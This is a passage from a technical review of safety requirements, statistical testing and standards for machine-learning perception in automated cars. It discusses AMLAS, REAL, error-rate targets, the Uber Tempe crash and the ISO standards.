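The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies". In the left-hand statement, $C_{\text{suf}}$ is a sufficient condition, so the classifier must answer "yes" for any image that meets it. Salay and Czarnecki's example is a standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, properly connected. In the right-hand statement, $C_{\text{nec}}$ is a necessary condition, such as being less than eight feet tall, so anything the classifier calls a pedestrian must meet it. A person in a wheelchair meets the necessary condition but not the sufficient one, so the network still has to learn such cases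 from examples.

Another kind of statement is an invariant, $F(g(I))=F(I)$, where $g$ is a change to the image $I$ that should not affect the classifier $F$'s answer, such as moving the figure sideways or adding snow. Engineers can also use context (a figure in a shop window may be a mannequin) or statistics (the heights in a data set should be distributed like those of real people).

These statements help developers check and extend the data, choose a type of network, train it, verify it afterwards and monitor its output in operation. The snow invariant, for example, lets a developer add artificial snow to a clear image and keep the label. During training, the loss can include a penalty for breaking a rule.

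Salay and Czarnecki's pedestrian rules are illustrations in an analysis of the standard. *ROAD-R* (2022) provides some experimental support. It added logical requirements to an existing driving dataset and found that the leading models of the time violated them in most cases. Models built using the requirements always complied with them and also performed better.

The main weakness is what Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. A rule about legs and torsos is usable only if software can recognise a leg, and nobody can completely define a leg either. They suggest describing the body as a wire frame that software can fit to an image, but the model they have in mind also learns partly from examples.

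The rules also have exceptions. Salay and Czarnecki say that both conditions hold "with high likelihood". A mannequin satisfies the sufficient condition, and a street performer on stilts may break the necessary one. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) sets the height limit at nine feet instead of eight and proposes using it to filter out false positives. This filter would remove the performer and any ordinary person whose height the system had overestimated. Shahbeigi and Hawkins consider partial specification the practical approach, but add that it is hard to say when a partial specification is sufficient.

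### SACE and AMLAS

The University of York has published two linked processes. SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole vehicle or robot, and AMLAS covers a learned component inside it.

SACE has eight stages. In the first three, engineers define the operating context and check that the definition is right, identify hazardous scenarios within it, and write a "safe operating concept" that contains the system's safety requirements. In the fourth, they pass those requirements down through subsystems to components, and explain at each level why the requirements still reflect the original intent. The other stages cover the design, hazardous failures, operation outside the defined context, and verification.

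AMLAS then covers the machine-learning component in six stages: scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Engineers first give the component a requirement that would apply equally to hand-written software, such as finding the pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. They then translate it into properties they can measure on a network. In Hawkins and colleagues' examples, the network must locate a feature to within five pixels and identify any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever the person's pose and across a defined range of lighting. The measures should reflect harm, since misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less serious than misreading it as 70. To catch bad requirements before training, experts review them, or engineers simulate a system that meets them and check whether it behaves safely.

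Several teams have applied AMLAS, including Borg and colleagues, who used it for the simulated emergency brake SMIRK. SMIRK's 93% target comes from an AMLAS example that has no derivation and only illustrates what a requirement might look like. Shahbeigi and Hawkins concede that neither process gives detailed guidance on how to define such requirements or judge whether they are good enough. AMLAS also takes the system's safety requirements as an input, and its safety argument explicitly includes the assumption that they are correct. Following AMLAS produces a document for every step, which helps engineers find gaps but not fill them.

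### From a hazard to a data set

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) lists what is missing from a requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road". Engineers still have to decide which characteristics define a pedestrian, at what distance and degree of occlusion the system must detect one, and how many misses in a row it can tolerate.

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) works through such decisions for a self-driving car approaching a crossing in Britain in daylight. The car has a stereo camera that takes 30 images a second. The team, from Bosch and the University of York, evaluated the approach on JAAD, a public data set. They used four properties of data from *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019). Data are relevant if they resemble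 what the system will meet, complete if they cover the range of conditions, accurate if the labels are right, and balanced if no class or feature is under-represented.

| Level | Requirement | Where it rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The car fails to stop for someone on a crossing | Which hazards to include; this derivation leaves out unnecessary stops |
| Vehicle | Stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing | That people cross the road only at crossings |
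| Component | From 50 metres, identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position | The top speed, the braking rate, and one metre as the meaning of "close" |
| Component, in numbers | Miss a pedestrian in no more than 1 frame in 5; place them within 50 centimetres | That later software can ignore a single miss; that 50 centimetres is a safe margin |
| Data | Include a "sufficient range" of pedestrians, surroundings, distances and cover; label every pedestrian; draw boxes at most 10% too large; represent each class comparably | What is sufficient or comparable, and whom to label as a pedestrian |

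The 50 metres are supposed to be the distance in which the car can stop comfortably from 60 km/h, but the stated braking rate gives a different number. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that comfortable braking takes off about 20 km/h each second. At that rate the car stops in three seconds and covers only 25 metres, because its average speed while braking is 30 km/h. It would travel 50 metres in three seconds if it didn't brake at all. The larger figure is safer, because it leaves a second and a half for the system to detect the pedestrian and decide, and it would be the exact stopping distance if the car braked half as hard. A reviewer who only checked that each requirement had a justification would miss the discrepancy.

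The one-metre rule is less cautious. Gauerhof and colleagues call it conservative because the car assumes that everyone within a metre of the crossing is about to cross. But the car also assumes that nobody farther away will cross before it arrives. At 60 km/h the car takes three seconds to cover 50 metres, while a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about four metres. Someone three metres from the crossing when the car has to decide could therefore be in front of the car when it arrives. The car would then have to brake later, and perhaps harder than is comfortable.

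As written, the frame rule allows no exceptions, and no classifier can be guaranteed to meet it. SMIRK's version is easier to test because it has to hold in only 99% of five-frame sequences, but it is stricter than SMIRK's 93% target for single images. If misses were independent, a network that missed 7% of frames would miss at most one frame in about 96% of sequences. Reaching 99% would require a miss rate of about 3%. In practice, misses tend to come in runs, because whatever hides a person in one frame usually hides them in the next.

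The box rule is only loosely connected to the 50-centimetre limit. For a person half a metre wide, a box that is 10% too wide is off by 5 centimetres, well inside the limit. But the box does not show how far away the person is, so the stereo camera has to supply the distance.

Data requirements still depend on the undefined concept. One relevance requirement is that pedestrians be of a type that may use crossings on UK roads. Whoever selects the images has to decide whether that includes a person on a mobility scooter or someone pushing a bicycle. All five completeness requirements use the words "sufficient range" without giving a number. Accuracy also needs labelling conventions, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest recording a pedestrian's position as the part of the body nearest the roadway, so that labellers treat partly hidden people consistently.

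The features people use to recognise something may sometimes be missing. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) gives the example of tyre marks, which help people recognise a runway. Some runways have few marks, so a network must not depend on them.

Balance is the hardest of the four properties to define, because the sources recommend different mixes of data. Gauerhof and colleagues ask for comparable numbers of each class and feature. In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, a data set is representative only if each condition occurs as often as the specification of the operating domain says it should. Salay and Czarnecki want more examples of high-risk inputs. Suppose one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair. A representative set of 10,000 pedestrians would contain 20 wheelchair users, while a balanced one might contain thousands.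 It is sensible to use both, because extra examples of rare and vulnerable people help a network to learn, but an estimate of the error rate in use needs test data in realistic proportions. A requirement for "balanced data" should therefore specify which data set it applies to.

### Human sight as the standard

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2022) uses human performance as the standard instead of defining the concept. If a human driver can still detect an object after some change to the image, the machine should too. Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe how this group applied the idea to geometric changes in automated driving.

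To write such a requirement, engineers choose a kind of change, such as rotation, and measure how far it can go before people stop recognising the object. The network then has to give the right answer up to that point:

$$h(T_s(x))=y\quad\text{for every } s\le s_H$$

Here $T_s(x)$ is the image $x$ after a change of strength $s$, $y$ is the correct class, and $s_H$ is the greatest strength at which people still recognise the object. $s_H$ is measured, unlike the $\varepsilon$ in local robustness, which a researcher chooses. The formula also requires the answer to be correct, not merely unchanged. In effect, it turns one of Salay and Czarnecki's invariants into a testable requirement by stating how much snow or rotation the invariant covers.

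Human sight is a poor standard at night, though. If drivers can't see someone in dark clothing on an unlit road, the rule doesn't require the car to detect that person, even if its radar could. The value of $s_H$ also depends on the experiment, because people see more when they study a still picture than when they glance at a moving road. Separate measurements for rain and for dusk don't give the limit for rain at dusk.

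### Benchmarks of domain concepts

Whether a data set is complete depends on what it is compared with. Barzamini and Rahimi (2022), in *CADE*, build a reference for this comparison from written knowledge. Their software takes a concept such as "pedestrian", expands it into related search terms, looks these up in a knowledge base and extracts the features that distinguish one variety of the concept from another. It then extracts features from the data set and subtracts them from the first list. The remaining features are ones that people write about but the data set doesn't show.

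Barzamini and Rahimi tried this on three widely used driving data sets and found several shared weaknesses, including under-represented varieties of the concepts. In a qualitative evaluation, the topics the software generated were about 75% relevant on average, so someone has to go through each benchmark and remove the irrelevant topics.

A benchmark of this kind can only contain what people have written down. If hardly anyone describes a certain sort of pedestrian, that sort may be missing from both the benchmark and the images, and the subtraction won't reveal it. Barzamini and Rahimi ask how much data is enough, but that can't be determined from a list of missing features. Even so, the method fills a gap, since Shahbeigi and Hawkins found no other work that gives data requirements a reference point.

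### REAL

The methods so far try to get the requirement right before the network fails. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, start from failures and use them to correct the requirement. Their framework, REAL, rests on an older formula from requirements engineering:

$$D, S \models R$$

$D$ stands for assumptions about the system's surroundings, $S$ for the system's specification and $R$ for what people require of it. If the assumptions hold and the system does what $S$ describes, it meets the requirements. For a learned component, $S$ includes the training data and the network, and many of the assumptions in $D$ are unstated.

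Engineers who use REAL write a grammar of possible scenarios, then use a search program to generate combinations that make the system fail in simulation. They discard failures outside the intended conditions of use and group the rest into "obstacles", such as "pedestrian too small". Then they change the data, the network, the surrounding system or the requirement, and search again.

Bennaceur and colleagues tried this on an automatic brake in the driving simulator CARLA. The detector was YOLOv5s, a small, fast network trained on the general image collection COCO. In 25 baseline runs, it detected both adults and children unreliably. The team then varied one or two factors at a time. With weather and clothing fixed, the system consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to brake, but did better with adults. The team also ran 15 tests for each combination of distance, direction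 and pedestrian type, and found failures at short range. Changing the clothing caused at least one late stop for a brightly dressed adult. With fog set to 50% and five runs for each pedestrian type, the system missed every child and sometimes detected adults late.

The team then tried five remedies:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A larger network, YOLOv5m | Average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the time per image rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds, and late braking at short range persisted |
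| Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of children | In scenarios that had always ended in a collision, none did in normal weather; in 50% fog, successful braking rose from 0% to 100% |
| Further training on 50 labelled failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures remained |
| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |
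| Stated limits for visibility, delay and confidence, with graded braking guarantees | A narrower, clearer claim, with no separate measurement |

These are large improvements, but their causes are less certain than they appear in the table. Bennaceur and colleagues blame the larger network's late braking on its extra delay, but that is only 1.6 milliseconds, in which a car at 60 km/h travels less than 3 centimetres. The 1,000 examples of children came from CARLA-BSP, a data set made with the same simulator as the tests, whereas COCO consists of photographs. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on simulated images, and that part would not carry over to real children.

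The cautious braking rule, which responds at 30% confidence, will probably brake for more things that aren't pedestrians, but the results for this remedy don't include a count of unnecessary stops. With two collisions in 25 runs, the true collision rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 1% and 26%.

Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They did not compare REAL with another process, and they say they can't separate its effect from that of the repairs. An engineer who noticed that a detector kept missing children might well have added pictures of children without any framework. The search also covers only what is in the grammar, so it can't test how the brake handles a person who falls over or a dog that runs into the road until somebody thinks to add them.

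The riskiest remedy in REAL is changing the requirement or the assumptions. If engineers remove fog from $D$, the formula holds again, although the car is no better at detecting children in fog. That can be right if the car stays off the road in fog. Bennaceur and colleagues kept 50% fog within the conditions of use because cars may plausibly meet it, and they treated extreme fog as a sign that the conditions needed clearer limits. REAL leaves such decisions to stakeholders, the people who use the system or are responsible for it, but none took part in the experiment.

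## How low must the error rate be, and can testing show it?

SMIRK's accuracy target of 93% came from an example in published guidance. Safety standards normally base such numbers on the harm a failure could cause. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety functions, sets a failure limit for each safety integrity level. A function that runs continuously may fail dangerously about once in 100,000 hours at the lowest level and once in 100 million hours at the highest. Aviation is stricter. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives the limit for a critical function such as flight control as one failure in a billion operating hours, or $10^{-9}$ per hour.

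The National Academies put the best accuracy on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, at 97.0% and the accuracy that a safety-critical system needs at 99.9999999%, and conclude that existing machine-learning methods can't close the gap alone. The 97.0% comes from a 2019 paper on a network called EfficientNet, and is the share of images for which the right class was among the network's five best guesses. Its first guess was right for about 84%. Newer networks do better, but even 99.9% accuracy would mean an error rate a million times higher than $10^{-9}$.

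### Errors per image and failures per hour

The comparison shows how demanding the target is, but the two figures have different units. ImageNet accuracy is a share of images, while the aviation limit is a number of dangerous failures per hour. Converting one into the other takes two more quantities:

$$\lambda = N\,q\,c$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of dangerous failures per hour, $N$ the number of images per hour, $q$ the share of images the classifier gets wrong, and $c$ the share of wrong answers that lead to harm. The road camera produces 36,000 images an hour, so a detector that is wrong on 3% of them makes 1,080 errors an hour. Nearly all are harmless, because nobody is in the way, another sensor detects the object, or the detector gets the next image right. So $c$ depends on the traffic and the rest of the car as well as on the network.

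Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, tried to make the conversion for motorway driving. In 2019, Germany had 19,980 motorway accidents with severe or fatal injuries over 252.8 billion kilometres driven. At an average speed of 100 km/h, that is one accident every 130,000 hours or so. They suggest that an automated car should be 10 to 100 times better than a human driver, or have one such accident every 1 to 10 million hours, roughly.

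Their model multiplies the rate of severe misses by the share of time in which a miss would cause a collision. They estimated this share at 19.9% from drone recordings of German motorways, counting the time a car spent behind a braking vehicle or within five seconds of reaching the one ahead. To meet the target of 10 million hours, a car may have at most one severe miss in about 2 million hours.

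Oboril and colleagues also ran the calculation in the other direction, from misses to collisions, for an academic laser-scanner detector with a recall of about 90%. In 1.4 hours of recordings, the detector made three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. They counted every frame as a separate miss, which gives 12.1 misses an hour and a severe collision about every 0.4 hours. Counting three events instead gives 2.1 misses an hour and a severe collision about every 2.3 hours. The calculation assumes that every missed vehicle is standing still, so neither figure predicts how often a real car would collide. Still, counting frames rather than events changes the result almost sixfold, and Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores how long a miss lasts. The model also assumes that misses are no more common in dangerous situations than in safe ones, which could easily be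 false, for example in heavy spray behind a braking lorry.

### Which misses matter

Recall gives every miss the same weight. Suppose two detectors each find 980 of 1,000 pedestrians, a recall of 98%, but the first misses 20 people at 100 metres and the second misses 20 people at 10 metres. At 50 km/h, a car takes about seven seconds to cover 100 metres, so at ten images per second the first detector has about 70 more images in which to find the person. Hard braking from that speed takes about 12 metres even with no delay, so braking can't prevent the collision if the second detector has not found the person earlier.

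Several researchers have therefore proposed metrics that weight errors by their consequences. *Safety-weighted recall*, from *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024), weights each object by how far away it is, whether it is on a collision path and how soon it would hit the car. In one setting, the distance score falls to zero beyond 30 metres. *EPSM* (2025) also considers how severe a collision would be, using the car's speed and the pedestrian's age to estimate the chance of death.

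Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, measure the effort an error would require of the car. For a missed object, this is the hardest braking needed to avoid it. For a phantom object, which the system detects but isn't there, it is the speed the car would lose by braking. They tested three detection systems on two public driving data sets, and 65% to 93% of the errors fell below their chosen thresholds for a critical error.

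Weighting errors by how much they would slow the car can also reverse a ranking of systems. On one data set, CenterPoint reported more phantom cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but the total speed lost to them would have been a third lower, mainly because AB3DMOT's phantoms lasted longer.

The scores can also be wrong. Kaul and colleagues' method ignores lanes when it checks for collisions, so about 90% of the missed cars it rated as critical on the same data set were outside the test car's path. They recommend using the scores to find failures worth studying, not to certify safety. A weighted metric also can't give a rate per hour unless we know how often each situation occurs.

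### Runs of misses

The timing of errors can matter more than their number. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 3% of frames, and the car is in danger if this happens ten times in a row, which takes one second at ten images a second. If the errors are independent, the probability for any given ten frames is

$$0.03^{10}\approx 6\times10^{-16}$$

or about 6 in 10 million billion. If they are fully dependent, the detector finds the person in all ten frames or in none, and the probability is 3%. The miss rate per frame is the same in both cases.

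Real detectors fall between these extremes. If half of all misses are followed by another miss, the probability of ten misses in a row is about 6 in 100,000. If 90% are, it is 1.2%, which is close to the probability under full dependence.

Kaul and colleagues found a case in which a detector missed a vehicle directly ahead for 38 frames, or about 19 seconds. The detector missed 40% of cars overall. At that rate, 38 independent misses in a row would have a probability below 1 in $10^{15}$, so the misses must have had a common cause. The detector may have detected the vehicle in at least some of those frames but put it in the wrong place, since they also counted a detection as a miss if it was more than two metres out of place.

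*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) tested the effect of gaps in detection by simulating one car following another. The share of simulations without a collision rose with the detection rate, but levelled off at a rate of about 75%. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough. This supports requirements like SMIRK's limit on runs of misses.

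### How long a test would have to be

Suppose a test ends without a single error. If the true error rate were $p$, the probability of getting through $n$ independent trials without an error would be $(1-p)^n$. Testers can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$ once this probability has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

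Showing an error rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials with no errors. If one error turns up, the number of trials rises to about 47,000. The same rule works for hours of operation:

| Target | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one vehicle running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| One severe accident in 130,000 hours (human driver, German motorways) | 390,000 | 44 years |
| One in 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 years |
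| One in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| One failure in 1 billion hours (critical aircraft function) | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

A company with 3,400 cars driving day and night could collect 30 million hours in a year, so a very large operator could collect enough hours for even the stricter road target. Collecting enough hours for the aviation target in a year would take about 340,000 aircraft flying continuously.

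The rule assumes that the trials are independent and representative of actual use, that the network stays the same, and that testers notice every failure. Consecutive video frames are not independent, so the number of separate encounters is a better count of trials than the number of frames. At ten images a second, 30,000 frames cover only 50 minutes and may show a few hundred pedestrians.

Retraining can introduce new errors, so strictly speaking the count of hours has to start again after each update. A company that updates its network every month would need about 41,000 cars driving day and night to collect 30 million hours between updates.

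Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show how an average can hide differences between situations. They tested the detector YOLOv12 on a public set of road images, where it found 16,101 of 24,650 people, a recall of 65%. Recall was also 65% in clear daylight, but 58% on rainy nights. In fog at dawn or dusk, the detector found only 5 of 22 people. With so few cases, the true recall there could plausibly be between about 8% and 45%.

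The pooled result looks more certain than it should because it treats all 24,650 people as interchangeable. Herd and colleagues also made a separate estimate for each situation and combined them, allowing for uncertainty about how often each situation occurs. The average recall didn't change, but their measure of uncertainty was 21 times larger, as if they had tested the detector on about 1,150 people. Separate estimates also require more testing, because showing an error rate below 1 in 10,000 in each of eight situations would take about 30,000 error-free trials per situation, including the rare ones.

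### Simulation and shared targets

Simulation can accumulate test hours much faster than driving. A thousand computers, each running 100 times faster than real time, would simulate 3 billion hours in about three and a half years. They would need less time if they simulated only dangerous encounters.

The result applies to real roads only if the detector fails on simulated images about as often as on real ones and the team knows how often each encounter happens. The simulation must also include every important cause of failure. If it omits one that causes a failure once in 10 million hours, the true failure rate is at least 100 times the aviation limit, however long the simulation runs.

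Designers can also divide the target among parts of the system. The National Academies describe this as normal practice, with radar or laser sensors added where a camera alone can't meet its share of the target. Suppose two independent channels can each detect an obstacle, and the system fails only if both fail in the same hour. If each fails about once in 32,000 hours, both fail together about once in a billion hours. Showing that rate for each channel takes about 95,000 failure-free hours of testing, which 100 vehicles running around the clock could complete in 40 days.

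This reduction in testing depends on the channels failing independently. If 1% of one channel's failures also disable the other, perhaps because of heavy snow, the pair fails about once in 3 million hours, some 300 times too often. Testing the pair directly would again take billions of hours, so designers have to justify independence by showing that the channels work differently and don't share causes of failure.

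The National Academies also suggest using a component that estimates its own uncertainty, so that the system relies on its output only when uncertainty is low. This works only if the estimates are also accurate for unfamiliar inputs. The National Academies list better ways to calibrate them among the research still needed.

### Allowing for sample size and coverage

*Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) adjusts accuracy figures for weaknesses in the evidence. Its example is a network that recognises roadworks signs so that an automated car on a motorway can return control to the driver. The network found 470 of the 480 signs in the test set, a recall of 98%.

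With $r$ successes and $s$ failures, they divide their confidence in the result into belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$:

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2}\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2}\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

For the signs, these are 0.975, 0.021 and 0.004. The three values correspond to a range of plausible recalls, with 95% of the probability between 95.6% and 99.1%. Herd and Burton recommend using the lower figure for safety.

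They then reduce $b$ and $d$ to allow for other doubts, and add the difference to $u$. One doubt is about calibration, or how well the network's confidence scores match how often it is right. Multiplying $b$ and $d$ by 0.995 for this lowers the cautious estimate to 94%. Another is about coverage, the share of specified combinations of light, weather and road conditions that the data include. Herd and Burton didn't measure coverage but tried several values. The cautious estimate falls to 91% at 99% coverage and to 70% at 90% coverage.

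It makes sense to trust a result less when the data leave out some conditions, but it is harder to justify how much less. The multiplication rule comes from a logic for combining opinions from sources that may be unreliable. Herd and Burton say the rule still needs testing against the actual statistical uncertainty. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies the same approach to a cone detector that found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, and adds uncertainty for doubts about the quality of the data set.

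The "+2" in the formulas amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data. These hardly affect an estimate based on 480 signs, but they dominate when data are scarce. In CUBICS, the only truck in fog at night went undetected, yet the method estimated recall for that case at 33%, mostly because of these imaginary results.

The method makes claims less likely to overstate the evidence, but it doesn't reduce the testing they need. When a test produces no errors, the method gives almost the same answer as the $3/p$ rule.

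### Certification by sampling

Levy and Perl want regulators to require a statistical certificate before a system goes into use. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable failure probability, $\delta$, and the range of input changes, $\varepsilon$, to which it applies. A developer would then have to show by sampling that the system's failure probability does not exceed $\delta$ over that range. Levy and Perl compare the authority's decision to setting a speed limit, because both require a judgement about how much risk society will accept. They say no major jurisdiction has yet made that judgement for AI.

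The sampling uses an existing tool called RoMA, which needs no access to the network's internals. RoMA creates random variations of one image within $\varepsilon$ and records the highest score the network gives to any wrong class for each variation. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), or can be rescaled to do so, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong class would score above a chosen threshold.

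A second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for many images of one class and averages the results. It then adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. The system passes if the resulting upper bound is at most $\delta$.

The published results come from earlier work on the tools. On collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact probabilities and took under 16 minutes, while exact calculation took hours and timed out on slightly larger networks. In a test on text with random typing errors, the estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, even though the scores didn't follow a normal distribution. Levy and Perl describe how a developer would test an emergency braking system for the effects of glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, weighting each by how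 often it occurs, but they don't report any measurements for this system.

These results are far from showing that the method can certify a rate of $10^{-9}$. An error of 1% is 10 million times larger than that limit. On a normal curve, a one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average. A sample of a few thousand variations will almost certainly contain nothing that extreme, so the estimate depends on the normal curve still fitting far beyond the data.

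Hoeffding's inequality avoids that assumption when averaging over images, but it requires far more of them:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2t^2}$$

Here $t$ is the margin of error and $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of being wrong. A margin of 1% at 99% confidence requires about 23,000 images, which is practical. A margin of $10^{-9}$ requires about $2.3\times10^{18}$ images, which would take 73,000 years to test at a million images a second. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and that developers may have to abandon systems that are in fact safe enough.

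The braking example also wrongly compares a failure probability per altered image with a limit per hour. At 36,000 images an hour, even a rate of $10^{-9}$ per image could produce one error in about 28,000 hours. gRoMA also starts only from images that the network already classifies correctly, so a detector that missed a third of pedestrians in ordinary images could still pass if it was stable on the rest.

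Levy and Perl's idea that a public body should set the limit before testing begins is still useful, because developers couldn't then choose a limit to suit their results. With present methods, the limit for a single component would have to be around 1%, and the rest of the system would have to bring the overall error rate down to the required level.

### Inputs chosen by an attacker

All these calculations concern errors that occur by chance, and Levy and Perl explicitly exclude attacks from their certificate. A detector that fails on one variation in $10^{12}$ beats a limit of $10^{-9}$ by a factor of 1,000, but it could still fail every time an attacker uses that variation.

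Attackers also undermine the assumptions behind the other methods. They can create a situation that was assumed to be extremely rare in simulation, or interfere at once with two sensors that were assumed to fail independently in the safety calculation. In face payment, the false match rate for randomly paired strangers doesn't measure how often a fraudster with a mask would succeed. On the road, one altered sign could fool every car that uses the same network, so failures across a fleet would no longer be independent.

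## What do the rules for automated driving require of perception?

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds from the car's recordings. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. The system tracked her until the car hit her, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

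| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane, beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane, beside the car |
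| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

### Why the changing class mattered

Each time the class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. But a system needs at least two positions to work out which way something is moving. In its simplest form, the calculation is

$$\hat v=\frac{x_t-x_{t-\Delta}}{\Delta}\qquad\qquad \hat x_{t+\tau}=x_t+\tau\,\hat v$$

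Here $x_t$ is the object's position now, $x_{t-\Delta}$ is its position $\Delta$ seconds ago, $\hat v$ is its estimated velocity, and $\hat x_{t+\tau}$ is its predicted position $\tau$ seconds from now. Software cannot estimate velocity this way without an earlier position, and in most such cases Uber's software treated the woman as standing still.

When the class stayed the same for a moment, the software had some history to use, but it also assigned each class a typical goal. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along that lane, so the software predicted that the woman would travel beside the car instead of crossing in front of it. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. At 1.5 seconds it planned to steer past her on the right, the side she was walking towards, but by 1.2 seconds that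 plan no longer worked.

The NTSB found that the design of Uber's system did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Gauerhof and colleagues' worked example has the same gap, because it assumes that people cross only at crossings. Requiring the system to expect pedestrians anywhere on the road would have helped only if it had classified the woman as a pedestrian. The system also needed a requirement to keep an object's position history when the object's class changes. Uber changed the system to do this after the crash.

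Accuracy on single images doesn't reveal this problem. Suppose a detector processes ten images a second and classifies a pedestrian correctly in 90% of them, with errors that occur at random and always give the same wrong class. Its answer changes between consecutive images 18% of the time, or nearly twice a second, so software like Uber's would lose the pedestrian's history about every half second. If a second detector calls every pedestrian a bicycle, the software keeps the history, which shows which way the person is walking. A car with the second detector could still hit someone if its software trusted the assumed goal more than the measured movement. Even so, a class that is consistently wrong can be more useful for predicting a path than one that is usually right but keeps changing.

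SMIRK's limit on consecutive misses might not have caught the fault either, because if a detection of any class counts, Uber's system had no misses.

Uber limited the system's braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s² per second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 42 metres to stop. The car was about 46 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction then would have left just enough room to stop.

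When the system recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. It did not alert her when this delay began. Uber had added the delay because it feared false alarms, which cause the "ghost braking" that SMIRK's designers rated as potentially fatal. Braking immediately at 7 m/s² could have cut the impact speed from 63 km/h to roughly 30 km/h, but it would not have prevented the collision.

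The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, because she was looking at her phone and an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing causes. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. Uber later told the investigators that its revised software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). That would have been early enough, but the claim concerns only one crash, and the engineers already knew its details.

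### How four standards divide the work

Four documents from the international standards body ISO cover how a car's perception can cause harm. They aren't laws, but regulators and customers often expect carmakers to follow them. The table applies each one to a car that fails to stop at a stop sign.

| Document | Source of harm | Example with a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | An electronic or software malfunction | A memory fault corrupts the image |
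| ISO 21448 | A function that works as designed but is inadequate, or foreseeable misuse | Snow covers half the sign |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Weaknesses of an AI component | The training data contain few snowy signs |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | An attack | Somebody alters the network through a false software update |

ISO 26262 was of limited use for a case like Tempe. Under this standard, engineers rate each hazard that a malfunction could cause by its severity, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how well a driver could control it. The rating determines how strict the design and checks must be. But Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and it discarded the position history by design.

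ISO 21448 is a better fit. Engineers who use it look for "triggering conditions", such as low sun or a person pushing a bicycle, that expose a weakness in a working system. They sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to make the known hazardous ones safe and find as many of the unknown hazardous ones as possible. The standard also covers misuse that a designer could foresee, which would probably include a test driver who stops paying attention after many uneventful hours. ISO published a first version in 2019, the year after the crash, and the full standard in 2022.

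ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies both approaches to AI components. Developers derive the component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, then specify the data, train and test the component, and assemble a safety argument. The process is much like that of AMLAS, and it too depends on getting the requirements right first. ISO can publish a PAS, or publicly available specification, with less agreement among its members than a full standard needs.

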